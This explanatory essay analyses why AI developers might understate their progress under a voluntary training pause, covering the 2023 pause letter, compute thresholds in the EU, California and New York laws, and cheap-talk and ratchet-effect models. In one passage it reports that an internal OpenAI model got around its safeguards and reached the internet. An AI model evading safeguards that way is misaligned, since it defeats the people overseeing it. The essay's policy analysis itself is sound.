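# Why developers would hide how close they are to the frontier under a voluntary AI pause

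## What did the 2023 pause letter ask for, and who would have had to stop?

A voluntary AI pause is an agreement among AI developers to stop some kind of training, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Training is the long, expensive computation in which a system learns from data. Every such agreement needs a limit, a level of capability or computation above which training must stop. In practice, the limit binds only the developers that others know have reached it. A developer close to the limit can therefore gain by appearing less capable than it is, not disclosing its progress, or continuing to train in secret. The size of that gain, and whether any terms or checks could cancel it, matter for any plan to slow AI by agreement rather than by law.

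The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, made the idea of a pause famous with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023. About a week earlier, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had released GPT-4, its newest language model. The Institute asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the Institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

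Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Other AI research could continue, as could the use of systems already on the market. The letter also proposed new regulators to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, but as institutions to build in parallel with the pause, not as a way of policing it. It called for the pause to be verifiable but gave no method for verifying it.

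By 5 May the Institute had counted 27,565 signatures, though it had trouble verifying them because pranksters had added people who never signed. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, advised on the text and signed it. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed. The prominent names include three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the head of Stability AI, a smaller developer. Most signatories had no training run to stop. Most of the people who did have one did not sign, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not among the prominent names.

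### The few who could train past GPT-4

*FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute published nine days after the letter, describes the request as addressed to "a very small pool of actors". It suggests using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for how powerful a system is. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the letter, wrote that "at most four" places could train a system beyond GPT-4 in the following six months. He did not list them, though he named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as developers whose training a pause might interrupt. The number was small because such training is slow and expensive and requires specialised equipment, expertise and good data. For the same reasons, he thought training was the easiest stage of the work to restrain.

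The pause would have affected these few developers unequally. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, the model that set the limit, so it would have had to forgo a more powerful successor during the pause. A rival with a weaker system would have given up nothing until it reached GPT-4's level, and could have spent the whole six months catching up without breaking the agreement.

Supporters thought developers would lose little by pausing for six months. When critics worried that other countries would catch up, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that. Zvi argued that OpenAI could keep gathering user data and improving GPT-4 during the pause, use the spare computing power for that work, and then train the successor half a year later with the benefit of almost half a year's progress. He added that if six months could seriously cut into OpenAI's lead, the lead had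 not been worth much.

Perhaps so. But both replies depend on how far behind the rivals were, and the rivals were the only people who knew.

Outsiders knew little more about the leading developer. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that at an MIT event that April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said. If so, the letter's drafters had been wrong about whether the leading developer was doing what they wanted stopped. His statement may well have been true, but the drafters could not have shown it if it was false, and a rival deciding whether to stop its own work could not have checked it.

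According to Business Insider, Altman also said at the event that OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 after finishing its training and before releasing it. OpenAI had therefore held an unreleased model for longer than the minimum length of the proposed pause. If someone had proposed a pause in January 2023 with the limit set at the best model then on the market, OpenAI would already have been over the limit, and most of the people negotiating with it would not have known.

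### Two developers and one limit

In *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, Mollman (2023) reported how Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answered the letter on a podcast. The interviewers asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied, adding that he saw no effective way to do it without governments. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, has terms for this problem.

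The two developers in this example are the *players*. Each chooses between two *strategies*, pausing at the limit or training past it. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything it cares about, including money and safety. The payoffs below are invented and, for simplicity, the same for both players. Each cell gives one developer's payoff, depending on what its rival does.

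| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Developer trains | 3 | 2 |

Both developers like a joint pause best. Being the only one to pause is the worst result, since the rival takes the lead and the world is no safer. An *equilibrium* is a combination of strategies from which no player would gain by switching alone, and this game has two. Both pausing is an equilibrium because a developer that switched to training would drop from 4 to 3. Both training is the other, because a developer that switched to pausing would drop from 2 to 0. The second equilibrium is stable even though it is worse for everyone, and it fairly describes the industry in March 2023.

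Whether a developer pauses or keeps training depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*p* on average, and training is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so pausing is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A developer can prefer a joint pause, think its rival is slightly more likely than not to stop, and still be right, by its own estimate, to keep training. This is one way to read Pichai's answer. It is also roughly the view of the Future of Life Institute, whose staff believed that the laboratories "themselves would like a pause" but felt competitive pressure, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. The letter asked for a "verifiable" pause because *p* would hardly matter if each developer could watch the other stop, and resume training if it did not.

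All of this depends on the 3 in the table, the payoff for being the only developer to train. If it were 5, it would exceed the 4 from a joint pause, and training would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Both developers would train and get 2 each, when both could have had 4. Reassurance would not help, because even a developer certain that its rival would pause would do better by training. Someone would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty. Much of the disagreement about voluntary pauses is about whether the real number is closer to 3 or 5, and it is hard for outsiders to tell what each developer believes it is.

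In reality, each developer is unsure of what its rival already has as well as what its rival will do, which is the only uncertainty considered so far. *Private information* is something one player knows and the others do not, and here the most important piece is a developer's true capability. A leader deciding whether to pause would like to know how close the follower is, because a six-month pause would leave it well ahead of a follower two years behind but would let one a few weeks behind catch up. The follower knows how far behind it is. It also knows that the answer will help decide whether the limit applies to it, so it has a stake in what the leader believes.

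This lets the follower benefit from its rival's pause without pausing itself, in three ways. It can under-report, claiming that its system is weaker than it believes it to be. It can stay silent and publish nothing about its strongest system. Or it can defect in secret by announcing that it is observing the pause while continuing the forbidden training, which one early critic of the letter called "stealth-defect". Leaders can do all of this too, if they have an unreleased system above the limit.

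Under-reporting, secret defection and silence call for different remedies. A good enough test of the system itself would expose under-reporting. Catching secret defection requires finding the training run. Silence involves no false statement to expose, so other people have to decide what they can fairly conclude from it. None of this shows that any developer did these things in 2023, when no pause was in force and developers had no limit to evade.

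### What happened instead

No joint pause followed. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported six months later that the work was "still charging ahead". After a year, the Institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up, with vast investments in the infrastructure for training larger systems. Musk told a conference in Paris in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to say for the record that there should be one (Fortune, 2023).

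Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, interviewed Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Institute, as the six months ran out. Tegmark said the companies were driving at full speed towards a cliff because there is a lot of money just past the edge. He said many of them believe that whoever arrives first will gain enough power from the technology to turn around and stop everyone behind. He added that thick fog covers the cliff, so nobody knows where the edge is. In The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, he calls the contest "a race to the bottom" and blames intense competition.

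Tegmark's account is hard to reconcile with the Institute's FAQ. A developer that expects the winner to be able to stop all the others places a very high value on being the only one to train. In the example, that value would be 5 or more, but the FAQ's argument requires it to be 3. If Tegmark described the companies' thinking correctly, a public promise by all of them to pause would not have been enough to keep them from training.

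The companies' leaders were willing to talk about the danger but would not name a point at which they would stop. In May 2023 Altman, who had not signed the pause letter, signed a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). In Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Aguirre complained that the leaders acknowledged a potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it might come about.

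The letter's supporters answer the charge that it failed by saying that stopping the training runs was never the main aim. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had not expected an immediate pause and had wanted people to feel safe asking whether to slow down. Zvi thought the direct effect on progress would be very small and valued the pause almost entirely as a precedent, arguing that people who want coordination later should start practising it early. He and the Institute both pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. He wrote that the biggest barrier to coordination is often a lack of faith in the others who might coordinate. A commenter under his essay, who had seen the letter being prepared, hoped it would create "common knowledge" that a great many people feared whatever came after GPT-4. Common knowledge is stronger than a widely shared belief because everyone also knows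 that everyone knows it, and so on.

In terms of the example, this is an attempt to raise *p* without changing the payoffs, which is sensible if the disputed number is 3. The letter had some success of the kind Tegmark wanted, since Axios credited it with helping to make it normal to express deep fears about AI. But it also split AI's critics. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) described that split in the letter's first days, and Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, thought its authors had lost credibility with the developers whose help they needed. The larger problem is that a laboratory can learn little about what a rival will do from thousands of signatures by people outside the laboratories, and even knowing that the rival is frightened would not show what it is training.

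Three and a half years later, the leading developers created that common knowledge themselves. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. The 2023 letter probably doesn't deserve credit for this. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, linked the new consensus to a warning from an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, and listed competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles to acting on the consensus. Eleven weeks later, Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws or real enforcement.

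OpenAI and Anthropic have each stopped some work for a while, on terms they chose separately. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, and that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model from November to January. OpenAI said its pause had hurt its competitive position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since concluded that only a legal mandate can make everyone comply, which is close to what Pichai told interviewers in March 2023.

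## How could anyone tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4?

The letter set its limit at GPT-4, so a laboratory that wanted to comply had to compare its own unfinished system with that model. Only OpenAI knew what had gone into GPT-4. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI when he wrote *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, presumed that the letter was aimed at OpenAI more than at anyone else. If he was right, the developer the signatories most wanted to stop was also the only one that could say exactly where the limit lay.

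"More powerful" had no agreed meaning either. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged this objection in its FAQ, but the same FAQ describes the request as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4". A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, which is different from its power because a small model can outperform a large one.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives pages of exam results but few details of how the company built the model. OpenAI disclosed that it trained GPT-4 to predict text from public and licensed data, then adjusted the model using human feedback. Citing competition and safety, it withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, how it constructed the dataset, and the training method. It also withheld the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations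 used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The GPT-4 Technical Report plots performance against training compute, but OpenAI scaled the axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Only OpenAI knew how much compute that was, so a rival couldn't use the graphs to tell whether its own training run had used more compute than GPT-4's.

OpenAI staff were no more precise in conversation. They told Fortune that GPT-4 was bigger than its predecessor and had learned from more data, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, described a "recipe for producing magic". In May 2024, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an entry in an index of how much developers disclose, still gave GPT-4 a score of zero for disclosure of its training data size.

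Outsiders could only guess, and the guesses could be very wrong. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used one of OpenAI's graphs to estimate that GPT-4 had roughly 17 trillion parameters. Training a model that size would have taken about 28 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), twenty times the largest dataset it identified. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Data on AI Models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* implies a similar figure, since it puts a model with a hundred times GPT-4's compute at 10²⁷. If these estimates are about right, a rival that believed the 17-trillion figure could have used a hundred times GPT-4's compute and thought it was within the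 limit.

GPT-4 itself could also change. If OpenAI had spent the pause improving it, as Zvi suggested it could, rivals would have had to decide whether to compare their systems with the March version or the improved one. The letter did not specify which version to use.

### Four ways to draw the line

An agreement could instead use test scores, training compute or distance from whoever is currently ahead. These measures differ in who holds the information and when it becomes available.

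| The line | Who holds the information | When it becomes known | Room for a convenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named model | Mostly the company that made it; rivals can test the released version | After training | Wide, because "powerful" can mean several things |
| Benchmark scores | Whoever runs the tests, usually the developer | After training, with partial results during it | Wide, unless the agreement fixes the tests and the conditions |
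| Training compute | The developer, and any company that rents it the computers | Planned before training and counted during it | Narrower; depends on what counts as training |
| Distance from the leader | Nobody has all of it, since each developer knows only its own position | After both have tested their systems, until one improves | Widest, because both positions are uncertain |

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, do not always rank the more powerful model higher. GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3.5, the model before it, on most of them. It scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth. But on the AMC 10, an American school mathematics contest, OpenAI recorded 36 points out of 150 for GPT-3.5 and 30 for GPT-4. The two tied on exams in English language and English literature. An older, specialised system scored 88.4 on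 DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, against GPT-4's 80.9. People comparing answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 side by side preferred GPT-4's only 70.2 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's *GPT-4* page says that in casual conversation the difference "can be subtle".

If GPT-3.5 could beat GPT-4 at something, a rival with a system slightly better than GPT-4 could easily have found a test on which its system scored lower than GPT-4. Agreeing on the tests in advance would prevent the rival from choosing such a test. But a tester could still get a lower score by making less effort, because scores also depend on how many worked examples the model sees first and whether it has to reason step by step.

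A limit based on distance from the leader never goes out of date. The EU's AI Act uses this kind of definition in AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage that defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. But recorded capabilities can leave out the most advanced system, as they did while OpenAI held GPT-4 unreleased. A follower could measure its distance from the leader's last release or from the internal model (one trained but not released) that it thinks the leader has, and report whichever gap is larger. The limit also rises whenever somebody breaks it, unless the agreement fixes the leader's position as of some date.

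### Is compute a good proxy?

The Future of Life Institute preferred to measure power by compute, which its FAQ called "a good proxy", but it did not name a threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarizes a debate about pausing held later in 2023, gives the example of "models using more training compute than GPT-4". Applying that threshold would require knowing how much compute GPT-4's training used, which OpenAI would not publish.

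There are still good reasons to prefer compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) links rising capabilities to ever larger training runs. It argues for using compute because compute can be quantified, measured early in a model's life, and verified by outsiders, none of which is true of "powerful".

OpenAI's own results support the link. The company measured how badly its models predicted text they had not seen, a quantity called the *loss*, and fitted a curve:

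*L(C) = aCᵇ + c*

Here *C* is training compute, and *b* is negative, so the loss falls as compute grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. If a single developer keeps to one method, its training compute is therefore a good deal of help in predicting what the finished model will be like.

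The condition matters because *a* and *b* describe a particular way of training. A rival with a method three times as efficient as OpenAI's could match GPT-4 with a third of the compute. If it used as much compute as GPT-4 did, it could train a model that would have taken OpenAI three times as much, without crossing the line. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarised, predicted similar loopholes, with developers building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. Size has since proved a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models small enough to run on a personal computer are so close behind the frontier that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in under a year.

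Developers also changed how they divided compute between the two broad stages of training: pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and work through problems. Until recently, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to use post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending only $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold figure a rough estimate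 that varies with the benchmark.

GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, but probably used less training compute. Epoch, which estimated this from outside OpenAI, thinks it very likely. If all the developers had agreed after GPT-4.5's release not to exceed its training compute, OpenAI could have kept the agreement, reported its compute truthfully and still released GPT-5.

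A limit set in 2023 would have worked no better. By Epoch AI's count, most of the best models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, so a limit at that level would have allowed most of them. It would have blocked Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model that did not clearly outperform its best competitors. Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-5 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, however, so the break in the pattern may have been temporary. Over long periods, compute still tracks capability. Each GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, so a proxy that is sometimes wrong by a factor of ten can still distinguish them. But it cannot rank two competitors a few months apart, and a pause depends on that comparison.

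The computation used to run a model further weakens the link between training compute and capability. When OpenAI tested how well it could predict GPT-4's programming ability, it kept only problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once given enough attempts, including some models with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. On problems like these, where a program can check the answer, a weak model can sometimes use thousands of tries to solve a problem that a stronger model solves in one, and those tries don't count as training.

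The count also leaves out a great deal of computing besides the final run. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for training runs or serving customers. Astral Codex Ten describes a common view in the 2023 debate that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. If that was right, a six-month pause that counted only the final run could have passed without stopping any work.

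### The thresholds now in law

Legislators have since set thresholds for training compute. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, as AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* sets out. California's SB 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figure, according to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Enforcement in New York begins in January 2027, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

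The three laws require developers to assess and report risks above these thresholds, but none forbids training above them. *Keep the Future Human*, a later essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting training to 10²⁷ FLOP and having a US regulator keep a register of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

A fixed compute threshold doesn't depend on OpenAI. Anyone can look it up, and a developer can compare it with its plans before training starts. It also partly solves the problem of unfinished models, because the California and New York definitions cover a developer that has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed it. But only the developer knows what it intends, and one that plans to stop just short of 10²⁶ operations can later decide to add more post-training.

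The total also depends on which computation counts. The AI Act Service Desk's text of the recital includes computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training material that another model writes. The California and New York texts list the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications, but do not mention synthetic data. If a developer spends 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations on training and 0.3 × 10²⁶ on generating data for it, its total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ under the European text. On a narrow reading of the American texts, it could honestly report 0.8 × 10²⁶, which is below the line. Epoch AI raises the harder question of whether a small model's total should include the computation used to train a large model that wrote its data.

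Outsiders can disagree about whether the whole industry is above or below a fixed compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the 10²⁶ threshold several orders of magnitude above current models and concludes that none meets it. Yet Epoch AI counts more than 30 models at GPT-4's scale, above 10²⁵, which is at most one order of magnitude short. Epoch's figures are also estimates. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch looked for benchmark scores as good as those of models known to exceed 10²⁵. It was therefore using capability to infer compute, although compute thresholds were meant to be a proxy for capability. Neither measure can identify a large model if its developer publishes no compute figures or benchmark scores.

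Fixed compute thresholds also become outdated. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed the threshold, and Epoch AI warns that regulators will have to handle a large number of them or raise it. Better methods also make the models below the threshold stronger. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would after two years achieve what had once taken 9 × 10²⁵. An understaffed regulator would want to raise the threshold, but a pause meant to hold capability constant would have to keep lowering it. The European Commission can amend its threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

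*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a company above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can use evidence of its model's capabilities to contest the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. This is sensible because compute tracks capability only loosely, but it also gives developers a legal reason to present their models as weak.

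### Honest uncertainty and deliberate understatement

A developer halfway through training may not know whether the finished system will pass the limit. Before GPT-4's training ended, OpenAI could predict the model's loss and its success on a set of programming problems, excluding the 15 hardest. GPT-4 still did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Other abilities were harder to foresee. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

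Even accurate test results from an unfinished model can mislead. This was less of a problem in 2023, when, according to OpenAI, GPT-4's exam performance came mainly from pre-training and human feedback made little difference to it. Post-training now contributes much more, so a developer could test a model before that stage, report the low score accurately and expect a far higher one within weeks.

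Suppose two developers both announce that they do not expect their next model to exceed GPT-4. One is honest and puts the chance at 30 per cent. The other privately puts it at 60 per cent and is understating. Outsiders begin by thinking that one such announcement in five is an understatement. If the model then does exceed GPT-4, the probability that its developer was understating is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 1/3.

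Even though the forecast was wrong, the odds are still two to one that the developer believed it. Three wrong forecasts in a row from the same developer would reverse those odds, but a six-month pause hardly leaves time for one. The calculation also assumes that outsiders find out how the model performed, and they may not if the developer never releases it.

The American laws have the same problem. Both states forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that had understated its model's abilities could cite real examples of abilities that nobody predicted. To show bad faith, an investigator would need evidence of what the developer believed at the time, such as its internal forecasts.

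OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions of a model's capabilities before large training runs, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. A dated forecast held by an outsider would be evidence of how capable the developer expected its model to be. But a developer that didn't want its beliefs on record could still decline to make the forecast, or delay the tests that would show it how capable the model was.

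## Why would a developer near the limit claim to be further behind?

The other parties to a pause can ask a developer directly whether it has reached the limit, even if it has registered no forecast and released no model. If a follower knows the answer and its rivals do not, it can say "below" and gain *v* by continuing to train, whereas saying "reached" would require it to pause.

*v* is the follower's total gain from continuing instead of pausing, including customers, revenue and a stronger position when the pause ends, minus any extra danger it thinks continuing brings. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a similar choice for the laboratories, which risk falling behind if they slow down and losing control if they press ahead. *v* is smaller when developers can still do useful work during a pause. Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model,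 but according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), its smaller internal research continues and will make up for some of the delay.

### The price of an honest answer

Suppose the follower has in fact reached the limit. An honest answer is worth 0, which serves as the baseline. A false one is worth *v* if the follower gets away with it. Rivals detect the lie with probability *d*, and then the follower forfeits *v* and pays a penalty *F*, which could be a fine or anything else it would rather avoid. On average, the lie is worth

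(1 − *d*)*v* − *dF*.

Honesty pays when this is zero or less, which means when

*d* ≥ *v* / (*v* + *F*).

The table sets *v* at 10. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| Penalty *F* | Lowest *d* at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 30 | 25% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 0 | 100% |

Even checks that caught four in five lies would not deter a follower from lying if the penalty were 2. If there were no penalty, a follower caught by its rivals would end up where an honest answer would have put it, so any chance of going undetected would make lying worthwhile.

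A purely voluntary pause is close to the last row. It has no legal penalty, so *F* consists of embarrassment, perhaps some resignations, and the distrust of other developers. A company that expects to catch up with the leader may consider these consequences small. Making *F* larger is a matter of how the agreement is written.

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 may raise *d* a little. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December to monitor the safety of their models, and would "aim to have" board committees review compliance by the end of January. The article lists no penalty for missing these milestones. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, recommends mandatory reporting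 of capabilities and legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers matter because a developer's staff are most likely to know that it has lied.

The formula probably understates the chance of detection needed to make honesty the better choice, because it assumes that a follower loses all of *v* when its rivals catch it lying. A developer that has already finished its training run keeps what it learned. If it keeps half of *v*, honesty is the better choice only when *d* is at least *v* / (*v*/2 + *F*). That threshold is 29 per cent for a penalty of 30. For a penalty of 2 it is 143 per cent, so even certain detection would not be enough.

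The formula also assumes that the follower cares only about its average payoff. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of rules for AI providers that know more than their regulators, makes the same assumption but cautions that real providers may be risk-averse. A risk-averse follower would be honest at a somewhat lower *d*. The formula also treats *d* as fixed, whereas a real inspector could choose when to look.

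Under a rule Anthropic recently adopted, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the capabilities of future models, Business Standard reports. Amodei has suggested that Congress consider a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Axios. If developers agreed to such a wait among themselves, each would have to decide whether its newest model advanced the frontier, and could avoid the delay by saying it did not.

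### When nobody can check

Now suppose that rivals cannot check, so *d* is zero. A follower that has reached the limit says "below" because it gains *v* and risks nothing. A follower that is below the limit also says "below" because it is true, so rivals cannot use the claim to tell the two apart.

If they thought beforehand that there was a 40 per cent chance that the follower had reached the limit, then after hearing "below" they should think the chance is

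(0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4.

Other developers learn nothing from the report. This also hurts an honest follower, which cannot reassure a leader that would have paused if it had known how far behind the follower was.

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can check it. Such a statement can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a company with a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If high ability would make her bored in the easy job and low ability would make her miserable in the hard one, she has no reason to lie, and the company can simply ask her. But if the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, her claim to be able carries no information, because she would make it either way.

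A follower under a pause is like the second Sally, except that it wants to look weak. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the general result that if the speaker always wants the listener to take the same action, every equilibrium is uninformative. Economists call these *babbling* equilibria because the speaker might as well be making random noises.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when two sides want nearly the same thing, a speaker can be believable but only vague. In the paper's model, the speaker in equilibrium reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

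An example shows why vagueness helps. Put capability on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and suppose a developer would like its rivals to believe it is 10 points weaker than it is. It might not want them to be further off than that, because it shares their fear of an accident and wants them to plan sensibly. If it could report an exact number, it would subtract 10, its rivals would add 10 back, and it would then subtract 20. But suppose it can only say "low", meaning below 70, or "high", meaning above. Rivals will guess the middle of the range they hear, which is 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". A developer at 75 would like them to believe 65, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it says "high", which is true. A developer at 65 would like them to believe 55, which is closer to 35, so it says "low", which is also true. The dividing line rises by two points for every extra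 point of understatement the developer wants. If it wants 25 points, the line reaches 100 and "low" covers every developer.

A pause with a sharp limit gives a developer just above it a reason to claim to be further behind, because a small difference in what rivals believe decides whether the developer has to stop. Its interests therefore diverge most from its rivals' near the limit, where the rivals most need to know how advanced it is.

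People are more honest than these models predict. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory tests of Sobel and Crawford's theory. Less information got through as interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but speakers' messages were consistently more truthful than it predicts. If half of the followers that had reached the limit admitted it out of principle, then hearing a follower say "below" would lower its rivals' estimate of the chance that it had reached the limit from 40 per cent to 25. But people in a laboratory play for small sums, and it would be unwise to count on as much candour from a company with billions at stake.

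### Hiding ability to avoid a harder target

In the reporting game, only a follower that has reached the limit has a reason to understate its progress. In practice, a follower safely below the limit may also have a reason if it expects the parties to negotiate again. The 2023 letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months, and anyone setting the terms of an extension would want to know which developers had become dangerous in the meantime. A follower that reveals how capable it is in the first round gives them a reason to lower the limit in the second.

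Economists use the term *ratchet effect* when people restrict their output because they expect good results to raise the next target or lower their pay. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a 1931 account of a tyre plant that paid by the piece. When workers in one department pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, the company cut the rate. After that they took care to earn no more than $7 a day, though they could have done much more. Economists have also applied the idea to regulated firms and to factories in planned economies.

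The theory requires repeated dealings, private information and no way to fix future terms in advance. A voluntary pause would meet all three conditions. It would meet the third almost by definition, because no party can bind the others to keep the limit unchanged.

Charness and his co-authors tested the effect on students in France. Some students played firms that rented out a food stand, and others played able workers who rented it. A computer played the less able workers. Each game had two stages, and the second counted double. The rent was low in the first stage. The firm then saw how much its worker had produced and chose a low or high rent for the second.

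An able worker who produced at full capacity in the first stage earned 35, then 34 if the firm responded with the high rent, for a total of 69. One who held back earned only 22.5 at first, but then 70 if the firm kept the rent low, for a total of 92.5. Able workers chose low output about 4 per cent of the time when the game had one stage, and 61 per cent of the time when a second stage followed. They had good reason to hold back, since firms charged the high rent after 92 per cent of high outputs and only 12 per cent of low ones.

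Cardella and Depew (2018), in *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, also found strong evidence of restricted output in a task that took real effort. But Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, found almost no effect in an actual workplace. They followed 1,294 new warehouse workers, some of whom had an incentive to slow down because the firm would use their speed to set later targets. The economists estimated that fully rational workers would have cut their effort by at least 5.5 per cent, but the actual cut was 0.1 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most workers seem to have missed the incentive because the scheme was complicated. In online experiments, people reacted much more strongly to a simpler version.

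A single limit is fairly simple to understand, and developers employ people to think about strategy. A developer is therefore more likely than a warehouse worker to notice that a good report now could lead to a lower limit later. This is a guess, since no experiment has put AI companies in that position.

The French experiment also found that competition reduced hiding. Able workers never hid their ability when two firms competed for each worker, and hid it only about 12 per cent of the time when workers outnumbered firms. MacLeod and Kanemoto had predicted the first result in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers*, because an able worker with another offer doesn't have to fear how the current employer will use the information. People also compete for AI developers' abilities, which is the main reason to doubt that developers would hide them.

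### The incentive to boast

Investors want to fund the strongest developer, customers want the best model, and researchers would rather work where the interesting results are. A company that says it has fallen behind risks losing all three groups.

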